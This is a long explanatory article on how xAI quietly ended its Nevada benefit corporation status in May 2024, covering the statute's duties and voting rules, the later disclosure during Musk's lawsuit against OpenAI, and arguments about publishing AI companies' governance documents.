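# How xAI ended its public benefit corporation status without announcing it

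## 2023: xAI is founded as a Nevada benefit corporation

xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk started in 2023, spent about a year as a Nevada benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a legal duty to consider society and the environment as well as its shareholders. It gave up the status in May 2024 and announced nothing, and the change became widely known only in August 2025. The episode gets attention because Anthropic and OpenAI use a similar legal form, and because LASST, a nonprofit whose full name is Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, concluded from it that the form "is not a robust way to ensure safe AI systems".

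xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which it began offering to users of Musk's social media platform X in November 2023, as The Decoder reported. Musk had earlier helped to found OpenAI, and xAI set out to compete with it. By early December 2023, according to Wagner (2023), in *Elon Musk seeks to raise $1 billion for xAI*, the new company was looking for outside investors. It has since become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, as reported in The Star's *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026), and now goes by the name SpaceXAI, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. It was still xAI when it gained and lost its benefit status.

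### Formation and the first press reports

xAI was incorporated on 9 March 2023 as X.AI Corp. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's online business portal, shows that on the evening of 14 April the state had only two documents on file for the company, an initial list and "Articles of Incorporation-For-Profit", both dated 9 March. Articles of incorporation are the founding document that a company files with the state, and a Nevada company can be a benefit corporation only if its articles contain a statement that it is one. The term "For-Profit" does not show whether xAI's articles contained that statement, because benefit corporations are also for-profit companies.

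xAI appears to have become a benefit corporation shortly after it was founded, although most accounts say it began as one. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that compares the governance of AI companies, xAI registered as a standard for-profit in March 2023 and amended its articles in April to become a benefit corporation. The portal showed no amendment on 14 April, so if the institute has the month right, xAI made the change in the second half of April.

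The public learned of the status in late December 2023, when Becky Peterson of The Information, a technology news site, reported that xAI had organised as a benefit corporation, "according to a late November filing with Nevada". That date does not match the April one. The November filing may have repeated a status that the company already had, but that is a guess.

It is unknown whether xAI itself publicised the status in 2023. Peterson found it in a state filing, and the outlets that picked up the story relied on her report. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* quoted the company's website, but only on its mission of speeding up scientific discovery, not on its legal form. The nonprofit LASST maintains that xAI told "at least one court and the public" that it was a public benefit corporation. Strictly, that term is the name of Delaware's version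 of the form, though the press also uses it for xAI. LASST gives no example of a statement to the public. The statement to a court appears in the *Verified First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2024), where xAI's own lawyers called it a public benefit corporation in November 2024, after the status had ended.

### What the status required

The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*, which dates from 2013, sets the state's rules for benefit corporations. A new company becomes one by declaring the status in its first articles. An existing company must amend its articles, with the approval of at least two-thirds of the votes in every class or series of shares. Ending the status requires the same vote. Each of a benefit corporation's share certificates must carry the sentence "This entity is a benefit corporation" on its face, which gives shareholders notice. Anyone else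 has to look up the articles or read the company's yearly report, because the chapter doesn't require companies to announce the status more widely.

Every Nevada benefit corporation must aim to create "general public benefit", which the Nevada Legislature defined as a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", arising from the company's business and assessed against a third-party standard. In 2023, Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups ‘Benefiting Humanity’* quoted the "material positive impact" wording from xAI's filing as the company's general purpose, and other outlets presented it as xAI's goal. The wording was copied from the statutory definition, which applies to every Nevada benefit corporation.

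A company can also write a "specific public benefit" into its articles, such as improving human health or promoting "the arts, sciences or advancement of knowledge". xAI probably did not commit itself to any specific benefit, including AI safety. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) gave xAI's registered purpose as "to advance human scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe", which would fit this category. But that phrase is very close to the mission on xAI's website, and in its 2026 edition the institute replaced it with the general wording that reporters had quoted from the filing.

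A company measures its public benefit against a third-party standard. Nevada's requirements for the standard focus mainly on the independence of the organisation that writes it. That organisation may have no material financial relationship with the company. Representatives of the industries it measures may fill no more than a third of its governing body and may not materially finance the organisation. It must take public comments for at least 30 days and publish its criteria, the weight it gives to each, and its sources of funding. The company, however, chooses the standard and applies it to itself, and the chapter expressly does not require a third party to audit or certify the result. The Decoder misread the law when it reported that an outsider would have to assess xAI's compliance every year.

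Such a standard must cover a company's effects on its workforce, its customers, the community and society, and the environment. None of these categories is specific to AI. The risk that a model might help someone build a weapon, for example, would have to fall under "community and societal factors", and a company could satisfy the law with a standard written without that risk in mind.

### Directors' duties and their limits

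The duties fall mainly on the board. Under section 78B.150, directors must consider how anything they do, or decline to do, will affect:

- the shareholders
- the employees of the company, its subsidiaries and its suppliers
- the customers, as beneficiaries of the public benefit
- the community and society
- the local and global environment
- the company's own short-term and long-term interests
- its ability to achieve its public benefit purpose

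Officers must weigh the same interests when they have discretion over a matter that may materially affect them.

Directors are required only to consider these interests. They need not put any of them above another, unless the company has stated that it will give priority to a specific public benefit named in its articles. Nevada already allows directors of ordinary corporations to consider employees, customers and society, so the main change for the board of a benefit corporation is that it must do so. A board that discussed the effect on society and then chose the more profitable course would have complied.

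The turbines at xAI's data center in Memphis show how little benefit corporation status might matter in practice. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, relaying a CNBC report, noted that xAI began running dozens of natural gas turbines there a month after dropping the status, and described this as a changed approach to the environment. The timing is suggestive, but the status would have required the directors only to consider the effect on Memphis's air before approving the turbines, and would not have forbidden them.

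The people breathing that air would not have had a claim under the chapter either. Under Nevada law, directors owe no duty to the beneficiaries of the public benefit just because they are beneficiaries. Directors pay no damages if the company fails to pursue or create public benefit, and the company pays none under the chapter for failing to create it. Directors also keep the usual presumption that they acted in good faith and on an informed basis. One argument for this leniency is that a duty to benefit society as a whole is so broad that almost any decision could breach it in somebody's eyes, and directors who faced damages for guessing wrong would have good reason to avoid the form. But the leniency also makes the duty depend heavily on the few people who can go to court over it.

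### Who can go to court

Nevada's name for the lawsuit is a benefit enforcement proceeding. It can concern a failure to pursue the public benefit, a breach of the directors' or officers' duties, or a failure to deliver or post the annual benefit report. In section 78B.190 the Nevada Legislature limited it to the company itself and to the following people, who sue "derivatively", that is, on the company's behalf:

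- a shareholder who held at least 2 percent of a class or series of shares when the problem arose
- a director
- a person or group that owned at least 5 percent of a parent company at that time
- anyone else whom the company's articles or bylaws authorise to sue

The first of these covers slightly more investors than it seems to, because an investor who holds 2 percent of one small series may own far less than 2 percent of the company. xAI's larger backers could well have qualified, but they also had the most to lose from a public quarrel with the company. A customer, a neighbour of a data center or a nonprofit such as LASST could have sued only if xAI had chosen to let them.

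The list also omits the attorney general. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute wrote that Nevada, unlike Delaware, gives its attorney general independent standing to sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, but section 78B.190 contains no such power. Gizmodo was more accurate in 2023, when it said that claims would have to come from a director or a large shareholder, though it cut its quotation from the statute in a way that suggested a general immunity from lawsuits. The restriction covers only claims about public benefit and the duties in chapter 78B, so someone with an unpaid invoice or a pollution complaint can sue a benefit corporation like any other company.

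Damages aren't available for failing to produce a public benefit, so a plaintiff who wins can realistically expect little more than a court order, such as one requiring the company to publish an overdue report. The court may also make the company pay the plaintiff's legal costs if the company broke the rules without justification.

### The annual benefit report

The yearly report is the most useful part of benefit corporation status for people outside the company. Under Nevada law, a benefit corporation must describe how it pursued general public benefit during the year, how much it created and what hindered it. It must do the same for any specific public benefit named in its articles. It must also explain how and why it chose its third-party standard, disclose any ties to the standard's makers, and assess its overall social and environmental performance against that standard. The board must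 state whether, in its opinion, the company failed in any material respect to pursue its public benefit purpose and, if so, describe how.

The company must send the report to every shareholder within 120 days after the end of the fiscal year, or when it sends them any other annual report. It must also post all its reports on the public part of its website, but the posted versions may leave out directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information. The chapter sets no separate deadline for posting. A company without a website must give a free copy of its latest report to anyone who asks.

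The SEC's *Form D* (2024), a federal record of a share offering in December 2024, lists 31 December as the end of xAI's fiscal year. If the same date applied in 2023, the 120 days ran out on 29 April 2024. That deadline would be the same whether xAI became a benefit corporation in April or November 2023, because both months fall in the same fiscal year and the chapter has no exemption for a first, partial year.

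xAI ended the status in May 2024. On this reckoning its first report fell due while it was still a benefit corporation, by a margin of somewhere between two days and about a month. That is thin. Had the first fiscal year closed on 31 January 2024 instead, the deadline would have been 30 May, and the answer would turn on the exact day in May. xAI could also have pointed to the alternative deadline, if it sent its shareholders some other annual report later in the spring.

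MediaPost, citing CNBC's report, wrote that xAI failed to deliver annual reports on its social and environmental impact. The plural is probably wrong, since xAI was a benefit corporation at the end of only one fiscal year and so could have missed at most one report. MediaPost also does not explain how CNBC established the failure. This matters because Nevada's benefit corporation law requires companies to send the report to shareholders and post it online, but not to file it with the state. Nevada's files would therefore look the same whether or not xAI had written a report. An outsider could check the company's website, but could not rule out that shareholders had received a report privately.

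If the report never existed, xAI very likely broke the one rule in the chapter that is easy to test. A large shareholder could have sued over the violation. The Nevada Legislature did not specify whether shareholders keep that right after a company gives up its benefit corporation status, and xAI gave up its status within weeks of the report's deadline.

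## 2024: the status ends by an amendment to the articles

xAI stopped being a benefit corporation in May 2024, probably in the first nine days of the month. MediaPost, relaying CNBC's account of the Nevada records, gives only the month. A note for investors, Sacra's *xAI Ends Public Benefit Status*, goes further and puts the end of the status "by May 9, 2024". The word "by" makes that a latest possible date. xAI may have filed the amendment on 9 May or earlier, and 9 May could also be the date of some other document that no longer contained the benefit wording.

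The status may also have ended after the filing date. Under section 78.390 of Nevada's statutes, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), an amendment takes effect when the company files it or on a later date that the company chooses, up to 90 days after filing. If xAI chose a later date, it could have filed as early as February, but nothing suggests that it did.

Even this rough date suggests that xAI left only two to ten days after the likely deadline for its first annual benefit report.

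At a minimum, the amendment deleted the statement that xAI was a benefit corporation, because deleting that statement is what ends the status. Sacra says xAI removed public benefit language from its charter (the articles), which suggests that the general purpose clause reporters had quoted in 2023 was also deleted. It is unknown whether the amendment changed anything else, such as the share classes. Once it took effect, the directors' extra duties and the yearly reports ended.

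### How a Nevada company leaves

Section 78B.120 sets the conditions for leaving, and section 78.390 supplies the ordinary procedure for changing a company's articles. Together they produce four steps:

1. The board adopts a resolution setting out the amendment and submits it to the shareholders.
2. The shareholders approve it by the same two-thirds vote in every class or series that joining requires, which Nevada calls the minimum status vote.
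3. An officer signs a certificate that contains the amendment, or the full articles as amended, and states the vote.
4. The company files the certificate with Nevada's Secretary of State.

The second step is harder because it requires two-thirds of all the votes that holders of each class could cast, so ignoring the request has the same effect as voting no. Every class votes, including any whose shares normally carry no vote. A company's articles can raise the threshold but can't lower it.

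A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. A company's Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. The founder holds all of Class B and some of Class A, and outside investors hold the rest of Class A.

| | Total votes | Founder's votes | Founder's share | Votes needed to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 30 million | 12 million | 40% | 20 million |
| Class B | 100 million | 100 million | 100% | about 66.7 million |
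| Both classes | 130 million | 112 million | 86% | a majority, which the founder has |

The founder could pass most amendments alone, but this one fails in Class A unless investors with another 8 million votes agree. If investors with 6 million votes approve and the others never reply, the amendment fails even though 60 percent of the class is in favour and nobody is against it. Investors with slightly more than 10 million votes, about 8 percent of all votes in the company, can keep the company a benefit corporation against the founder's wishes.

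Nevada law requires the same two-thirds vote for any merger, conversion or share exchange that would end the status, and for a sale of substantially all the company's property outside the usual course of business.

Section 78B.120 requires little beyond the vote. The company does not have to give a reason, announce the change, or get a regulator's consent. Leaving the decision entirely to the shareholders makes sense if the status is mainly a bargain among investors, but less sense if it is also a promise to the public, because the public has no part in ending it.

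xAI's motive is undocumented. MediaPost notes that Musk was in litigation with OpenAI at the time, and Sacra portrays xAI without the status as a company built for raising capital and expanding quickly. The first is an observation about timing and the second about effect, and neither is evidence of why xAI acted.

The voting rule gives any company that expects to give up the status a reason to do so early. Each new series of shares gets its own vote, so each funding round can create another group of investors able to block the change. xAI was looking for outside investors from late 2023, so it may have acted early for this reason. A request from an investor, or a board that disliked the reporting duty, could also explain the timing.

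### No right to be bought out

When an existing company becomes a benefit corporation in Nevada, section 78B.110 lets shareholders who object require the company to buy their shares at market value. Section 78B.120 gives no such right to shareholders who object to ending that status.

The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 92A* (2024), which deals with mergers and similar transactions, does not supply the missing right to a buy-out either. It lists the events that entitle shareholders to one, including mergers, conversions into another type of entity, certain share exchanges and some narrower cases, but not an amendment that ends benefit corporation status.

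The general corporation law does not appear to fill the gap either. In the contents list of Justia's *Chapter 78* (2025), only the heading of section 78.3793 mentions dissenting stockholders, and that section is part of the rules on acquiring a controlling stake.

A shareholder who objected to xAI's amendment had no automatic right to be bought out. Chapter 92A lets a company grant that right through its articles, its bylaws or a board resolution, but it is unknown whether xAI had done so.

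A private company that ends its status through a merger needs the same two-thirds vote, but it will usually also have to offer shareholders who object the fair value of their shares. A company that amends its articles does not have to make that offer.

There is a plausible case for treating the two directions differently, because a buy-out protects investors against financial loss. An investor who bought into an ordinary company may lose money when it takes on social duties, but dropping those duties is less likely to reduce the value of the shares.

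But this reasoning doesn't account for people who invested because of the duties. If they hold a third or less of their class, they can't block the company from ending the status by themselves, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell.

### Who could have known

xAI's main investors must have known about the change, assuming that the company followed the law, because the amendment needed their votes. Smaller shareholders may not have known. Chapter 78 provides for shareholders to act by consent without a meeting, so a company may be able to collect signatures from its largest investors and stop once it has enough.

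A buy-out right would have helped here too, because it comes with a notice. When SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026, the *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) provided for sending every xAI shareholder the statutory notice about dissenters' rights within ten days of the first merger. The 2024 amendment required no such notice unless xAI's own documents called for one.

The Secretary of State's office had the certificate from the day xAI filed it. Section 78.390 requires the certificate to state the vote, so the file should show how much support the amendment received. The section does not require the voters' names or the company's reasons, nor does it expressly require a breakdown by class.

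Neither MediaPost nor Sacra reports the result of the vote. A nearly unanimous result would suggest that few investors cared about keeping the status, while one close to the two-thirds minimum would suggest that some valued it, or at least did not bother to reply.

Everyone else could have found the amendment only by looking for it in the state's records. The filing list on SilverFlume, the state's portal, gives little detail. In the April 2023 printout, each entry has dates, a filing number and a document type, with columns for the type of amendment and for viewing the document. The printout lists xAI as a "Domestic Corporation (78)", after the chapter that governs ordinary corporations. It probably predates xAI's benefit status, so it can't show whether the portal labels benefit corporations differently.

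Someone who checked the list in the summer of 2024 would probably have seen that xAI had amended its articles, but would have had to open the document to learn what had changed. Few people had a reason to check. Press reports in December 2023 had described xAI as a benefit corporation, and xAI did not announce the change.

### xAI's legal form since 2024

xAI has been through two large mergers since then. The first was with X, Musk's social media company, and took effect on 28 March 2025, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for SpaceX's planned stock market listing. It describes the deal as xAI's acquisition of X Holdings Corp. and says that the two were under common control. xAI had given up its benefit status more than ten months earlier, so it did not need a minimum status vote to protect that status in the merger.

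By January 2026 the group's parent company was X.AI Holdings Corp., a Nevada corporation separate from the X.AI Corp. that Musk's team had registered in March 2023.

SpaceX acquired the parent, X.AI Holdings Corp., on 2 February 2026 through two back-to-back mergers. First, a SpaceX subsidiary merged into the parent, which made SpaceX its sole owner. The parent then merged into a second SpaceX subsidiary, a Nevada limited liability company (LLC), which took the name X.AI Holdings LLC.

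Unlike the end of xAI's public benefit corporation status, its combination with SpaceX was announced. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported that Musk had signed a statement on SpaceX's website and that the deal valued xAI at $250 billion.

The merger agreement also suggests that the parent was not a benefit corporation. It required xAI's side to obtain only a majority of the total voting power and a majority of the voting power of the preferred shares. A benefit corporation would have needed two-thirds of each class and series to approve a merger that ended its status, and X.AI Holdings Corp. had eight classes and series with shares outstanding.

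The agreement's drafters evidently did not think they were dealing with a benefit corporation. This evidence is not quite proof, because SpaceX was already the only shareholder when the parent became an LLC and could have supplied any vote needed then by itself.

X.AI Holdings LLC can't be a Nevada benefit corporation because Chapter 78B defines a benefit corporation as a type of corporation, which excludes LLCs. To regain the status for X.AI Holdings, SpaceX would first have to turn it back into a corporation.

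The legal form of the company that runs xAI's business is less clear. *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a page by the privacy group S.T.O.P. about xAI's challenge to a California law on AI training data, calls the company "xAI LLC", but Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* calls the plaintiff in another lawsuit "xAI Corp." These may be different companies in the group, or one company under an old and a new name.

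If the company founded in 2023 is now an LLC, it too is ineligible for the status. If it is still a corporation, it could adopt the status again through another amendment and two-thirds vote, but there is no sign that it has.

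## 2025 and 2026: the change comes to light during Musk's case against OpenAI

The change became public on 25 August 2025, about fifteen months after the status ended. LASST posted its findings and CNBC ran its report that day, according to the references in the Future of Life Institute's later index. MediaPost credits only CNBC, but LASST lists the discovery among its own work: "We dug into the corporate filings of xAI". LASST doesn't explain how it got the documents. It regularly files public records requests, but it may not have needed one here because the amendment was already on file with the state.

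LASST, which uses legal advocacy to reduce the risks of advanced AI and biotechnology, had already campaigned against the OpenAI restructuring that Musk was fighting in court. It helped organise Not For Private Gain, a coalition that asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect OpenAI's charitable mission from the restructuring. It also helped write a brief that Encode, an AI advocacy group, filed in Musk's case. LASST therefore had little reason to help OpenAI by embarrassing Musk. It used xAI's records to criticise OpenAI's plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. LASST reasoned that if xAI could drop that status without telling anyone, adopting it would not reliably make OpenAI's AI safe.

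The xAI case supports part of that criticism, because it shows that a company can drop the status without the public noticing. It shows much less about how the status affects decisions while a company holds it, since xAI held it for only about a year and no public account exists of how its board applied it. Unlike xAI, which had no nonprofit parent, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation would presumably have a say in any attempt to drop the status.

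MediaPost reports no response from xAI. The nearest thing to one is the first page of a lawsuit that xAI brought three days later against a former engineer, Xuechen Li. In xAI's *Complaint* (2025), the company appears simply as "a Nevada corporation". That was accurate, but it was not a correction, since a benefit corporation is a Nevada corporation too and a different law firm wrote the document. (The complaint also describes X.AI LLC as a wholly owned subsidiary of X.AI Corp., so in August 2025 these were two separate companies.)

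### Who had the status wrong

Before the disclosure, people with good reason to check still described xAI as a benefit corporation. In late 2024, after xAI raised $5 billion at a valuation of $50 billion, the law firm Farrell Fritz asked in *From Algorithms to Altruism* whether the investors had overlooked the company's structure as a benefit corporation. xAI had ended that status about half a year earlier.

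In May 2025, Fortune (2025) named xAI alongside Anthropic as an AI company that had chosen to be a public benefit corporation. The Future of Life Institute still listed xAI as a benefit corporation that July, in an index partly about how AI companies govern themselves.

The most surprising mistake was in OpenAI's counterclaims of 9 April 2025, which described xAI as "a public benefit corporation formed under the laws of Nevada" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's lawyers were accusing Musk of a long campaign of harassment and clearly could have used the fact that xAI had given up this status. They seem to have taken the description from xAI's own complaint, which has the same wording and the same San Francisco address.

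### The Memphis turbines

CNBC's report connected the loss of the status with the natural gas turbines that xAI began running at its Memphis data center a month later. According to the passage MediaPost quotes, xAI and its supplier, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, initially promised to use pollution controls on the turbines, but these were not in place by August 2025.

xAI may have planned the turbines before the status ended. It finished Colossus 1, the Memphis data center, in 122 days (Ostrovsky, 2026, *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles*), but even at that pace, a month is not long to find, deliver and connect dozens of turbines. If xAI chose them before the amendment, its directors did so while they still had a duty to consider the environment. If they decided afterwards, the old duty would still have left them free to go ahead, so neither case supports the idea that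 the status would have prevented the turbines.

Had xAI remained a benefit corporation, it would have owed a report on 2024 by about the end of April 2025, including an assessment of its environmental performance. That report might have given some information about the turbines, which would have been hard to leave out of an honest assessment. But xAI would have chosen the standard for the assessment and could have withheld proprietary information. It also reportedly failed to deliver a report while it was a benefit corporation, which gives little reason to expect a frank one later.

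*AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, a Basis Point Insight commentary, draws the opposite lesson from Memphis. It describes xAI as a public benefit corporation and cites the polluting data center as evidence that the form does not work. But xAI had already given up that status when the turbines started, so at most the planning, and not the turbines' operation, can show how a benefit corporation behaves.

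The enforceable laws on the turbines apply to benefit corporations and ordinary companies alike. The civil rights organisation NAACP accused xAI of violating one of these laws, the Clean Air Act, in what MediaPost described as a lawsuit.

### What xAI told the court

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued, arguing that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission, and xAI joined the case as a plaintiff. The plaintiffs listed xAI as "a Nevada benefit corporation" on the first page of their amended complaint in November 2024, six months after xAI had given up that status.

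The following spring, in xAI's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 22 May, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff still called the company "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk to help accelerate scientific research via AI". The same paragraph gives xAI's reasons for suing, including that AI development should proceed "in a safe and responsible manner" for society at large. So the status helped to present a commercial rival of OpenAI as a company acting for the public.

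CNBC wrote that even Musk's attorney "appeared to be unaware of the change". This is an inference from the filing, and no statement by Toberoff confirms it. According to a footnote in the May complaint, the plaintiffs had rewritten only three of their claims under a court order. Their other edits corrected grammar and cross-references and removed claims and parties the court had dismissed. The sentence about xAI was therefore left over from November, which weakens CNBC's inference.

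The May complaint also kept other text that was plainly out of date. It still refers to OpenAI's rise in value "in the merely three months since" the original complaint, which fit the November version but not one filed six months later. The May filing may show only that nobody had reread the old text.

The November version may have described xAI wrongly because Toberoff didn't know its status had changed, or because he relied on press reports from 2023. He may also have known and left the description in, but it is hard to see what xAI stood to gain that would justify the risk, since anyone could look up the filing. xAI itself knew its legal form, and the November document was titled a "verified" complaint. That normally means at least one plaintiff has sworn to its accuracy, so the mistake may not have been Toberoff's alone.

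The error probably did not affect the case. The claims concerned what OpenAI and its partners had done, and none obviously depended on xAI being a benefit corporation.

### The charge of hypocrisy

The timing made xAI look bad. When xAI dropped its status, Musk was already suing OpenAI and accusing it of putting profit ahead of its mission. He later tried to stop a restructuring that would have given OpenAI's for-profit arm much the same legal form that xAI had just given up.

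In its counterclaims, OpenAI says its founders agreed in 2017 that they needed a for-profit entity to raise money. That September, it says, Musk had his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, register a Delaware public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. The other founders refused to give Musk control, and the plan collapsed. By this account, Musk had once wanted OpenAI itself to take this form. He later used Nevada's version for xAI, abandoned it there, and went to court against OpenAI's plan to become a public benefit corporation.

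Musk answered repeatedly at the trial in April 2026 that he had no objection to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a nonprofit into one. "That's having your cake and eating it too," he testified, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). When OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked why he had never formed a nonprofit to develop advanced AI, Musk replied that he had, by creating OpenAI. "Why would I create another one?" he added, according to Piedmont Exedra.

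This reply is a good one on the central point. xAI was never a charity and held no donated assets. Its investors received shares, and shareholders had to approve the amendment. Musk received no shares for the $38 million he gave OpenAI, and he testified that he gave it because OpenAI had committed to remaining a nonprofit. Someone can consistently believe that a charity must keep its assets for its charitable purpose and that a for-profit company may change its legal duties when its owners agree.

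The reply leaves out that xAI had adopted a public purpose, dropped it without an announcement, and then gone on claiming public benefit status in a case about another organisation's broken promises. The purpose was broad and nearly impossible for outsiders to enforce, so giving it up was a much smaller step than converting a charity. Even so, the public could reasonably have expected to hear about the change.

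Musk's testimony also went beyond the conversion of nonprofits. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported his view that the people building artificial general intelligence (AI that could match humans across most work) should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". He also argued that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit. Those arguments apply to xAI as much as to OpenAI. They would also have applied when xAI was a benefit corporation, because it was already raising money from investors.

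Musk's bid for OpenAI arguably undermines his reply more than xAI's legal form does. Savitt pointed out that in February 2025 Musk and several for-profit investors had offered to buy OpenAI's assets, which implied that they would run them for profit. A sale differs from a conversion because the nonprofit would have been paid for the assets, but the technology would still have ended up in a for-profit company, this time with Musk among the owners.

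### The testimony and the verdict

On 29 April 2026 Savitt asked Musk whether operating an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk answered that it "creates some safety risk", and agreed that xAI had that risk. He also acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company, but avoided saying more. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, was in the quiet period before its planned share offering, when securities rules restrict what a company can say publicly. The next day Savitt had Musk confirm that Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink were also for-profit, and that xAI had not open-sourced its latest models.

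These answers do not show that xAI had changed, since they would have been equally true in 2023, when it was a benefit corporation, which is also a for-profit company. Savitt's questions only distinguished nonprofits from other organizations. They did not cover whether xAI's directors had once had wider duties, or why those duties ended.

The end of xAI's public benefit corporation status does not seem to have come up at the trial. Axios, Bloomberg and Piedmont Exedra do not mention it in their reports on Musk's testimony, and neither does KTVU's *Live updates*, a running account from the courthouse that also covers the closing arguments. News coverage of a three-week trial leaves a lot out, so someone may have mentioned it in passing.

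OpenAI's lawyers had at least one good opportunity to raise xAI's change of status. On 4 May Musk's lawyer Steven Molo, questioning OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pointed out that OpenAI had become a public benefit corporation with no cap on investors' profits. An obvious reply was that xAI had given up even that status. But in her closing argument OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued more simply that if Musk really believed such AI had to come from a nonprofit, he would have made xAI one, but "He launched it as a for-profit."

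They may have had tactical reasons. To tell the jury that xAI had dropped its public purpose, they would have had to say that it once had one, and they would have drawn attention to how easily a company can give up public benefit corporation status, which OpenAI had just adopted. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had also narrowed the subject, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," as Fortune (2026) reported. When Molo insisted that the risk of extinction was real, she said it was "also ironic that your client is developing the same technology".

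On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Because the decision was based on the statute of limitations, it left his core arguments "largely unaddressed", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (2026).

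## What the case shows about publishing governance documents

The xAI case lends itself to an argument that AI companies should publish the documents that govern them. The argument has four steps:

1. A company gains trust by adopting a legal form that commits it to a public mission.
2. Its board and shareholders can later change the form without telling anyone else.
3. Outsiders go on relying on the old form.
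4. Companies should therefore publish their governing documents and announce important changes to them.

No prominent critic appears to have used the xAI case to make the whole argument for publishing governance documents. LASST, which found the change, used it to criticise the legal form, not to call for disclosure. The Future of Life Institute noted in its next index that xAI "quietly amended its corporate charter again", but made no recommendation based on it.

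Others have called for more disclosure without citing the lost status. In 2026, two former OpenAI employees and several nonprofits, including LASST, wrote to prospective investors in SpaceX. WIRED reported that they wanted xAI to publish a safety and governance plan if it kept developing frontier models. A month before xAI's change of status came to light, Christopher Marquis, a management professor at Cambridge, argued in Basis Point Insight that AI companies that are public benefit corporations should have to publish detailed annual reports and undergo independent audits.

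### How much anyone relied on the status

Public benefit status earned xAI some goodwill, though not from everyone. In 2023 The Decoder wrote that xAI was "committed to operating in the best interests of all stakeholders", a stronger commitment than Nevada law required. Gizmodo was more reserved, writing that the structure put the public good alongside profit "on paper".

The evidence for the third step is weaker than it looks, because most of it consists of people repeating a label. In January 2025, for example, Naked Capitalism's *How Is It That xAI's (Naïve) Grok Does Not Reveal that xAI* (2025) asked why the chatbot did not mention that its maker was a public benefit corporation, although that status had ended eight months earlier. But there is no sign that anyone acted on the mistake. It is unknown whether any employee joined xAI, or any investor put money in, because they thought it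 was still a public benefit corporation.

The July 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute comes closest to real reliance, since it was meant to help people judge how AI companies govern themselves. Its sources show how the error survived. For xAI's legal form, it cited The Information's 2023 article, a website called The Review Stories, and Nevada's 2014 general description of benefit corporations, but not xAI's own filings. One of the links ends in a tag from ChatGPT, which suggests that a chatbot supplied it.

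### What publication would have changed

The main difficulty for the argument is that xAI's amendment was already in Nevada's public records. What outsiders lacked was a reason to look.

It would still have helped if xAI had kept its current articles on its own website. The Future of Life Institute cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's own web pages, so its researchers would probably have read xAI's articles too if they had been as easy to find. The lawyers at Farrell Fritz, who analysed xAI as a benefit corporation in late 2024, might also have read them, and the change could then have come out about eight months sooner. This assumes that xAI would have replaced the old version promptly. An outdated copy there would have done more harm than no copy, because people would have trusted it.

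Publishing shareholder and trust agreements would not have exposed the change, because xAI's benefit status depended on its articles. These agreements are private contracts that can settle who appoints directors and what particular investors can veto, and companies generally don't file them with the state. An agreement among xAI's shareholders might have shown how they had promised to vote, but not that the status had ended.

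A two-sentence announcement on xAI's website would have revealed the change in May 2024, and reporters who had covered the company's adoption of the status would have had an obvious follow-up story. The case therefore supports a duty to give notice of such changes much more directly than a duty to publish governance documents.

Such a duty would need limits, because startups amend their articles often, usually to create shares for a new funding round, and a notice about every amendment would make the few important ones easy to miss. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's September 2026 amendment to its certificate of incorporation (Delaware's name for the articles) included a 1,000-to-1 reverse split of one class of shares. Few people would need an announcement about that change. A duty limited to changes in a company's purpose,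 its legal form or the control of its board would have covered what xAI did but few other amendments.

A voluntary promise to announce changes would also be easy to break, since a company could drop the promise without announcing it. Nevada could avoid this by letting an amendment that ends the status take effect only after the company has posted a notice. The state already lets companies choose a later effective date, so a short delay would not be unusual.

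### Objections

Investors have reason to want their agreements with a company kept confidential, because a later investor could use the terms they negotiated as a starting point for its own demands. This is a reasonable objection to publishing shareholder agreements, but it doesn't apply to posting articles that the state already makes public or announcing that they have changed.

A company could publish even the agreements, blacking out prices and names but leaving the rules on control visible. Those rules can matter a great deal. According to loops, an earlier version of Anthropic's certificate required approval from either 61 percent of the directors or one particular director for matters listed in a secret agreement. Someone who read only the certificate would have known about this requirement but not which matters it covered.

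The direct cost of publishing is a weaker objection, since a company has already drafted and filed its articles and can post them for almost nothing. The indirect drawbacks could be larger. If every change to a mission brings bad press, lawyers may advise founders to write vaguer missions or to avoid the public benefit form altogether. xAI had little room to become vaguer, since its known general purpose was the statute's own wording, but a company with a specific commitment to safety might hesitate to put it in writing.

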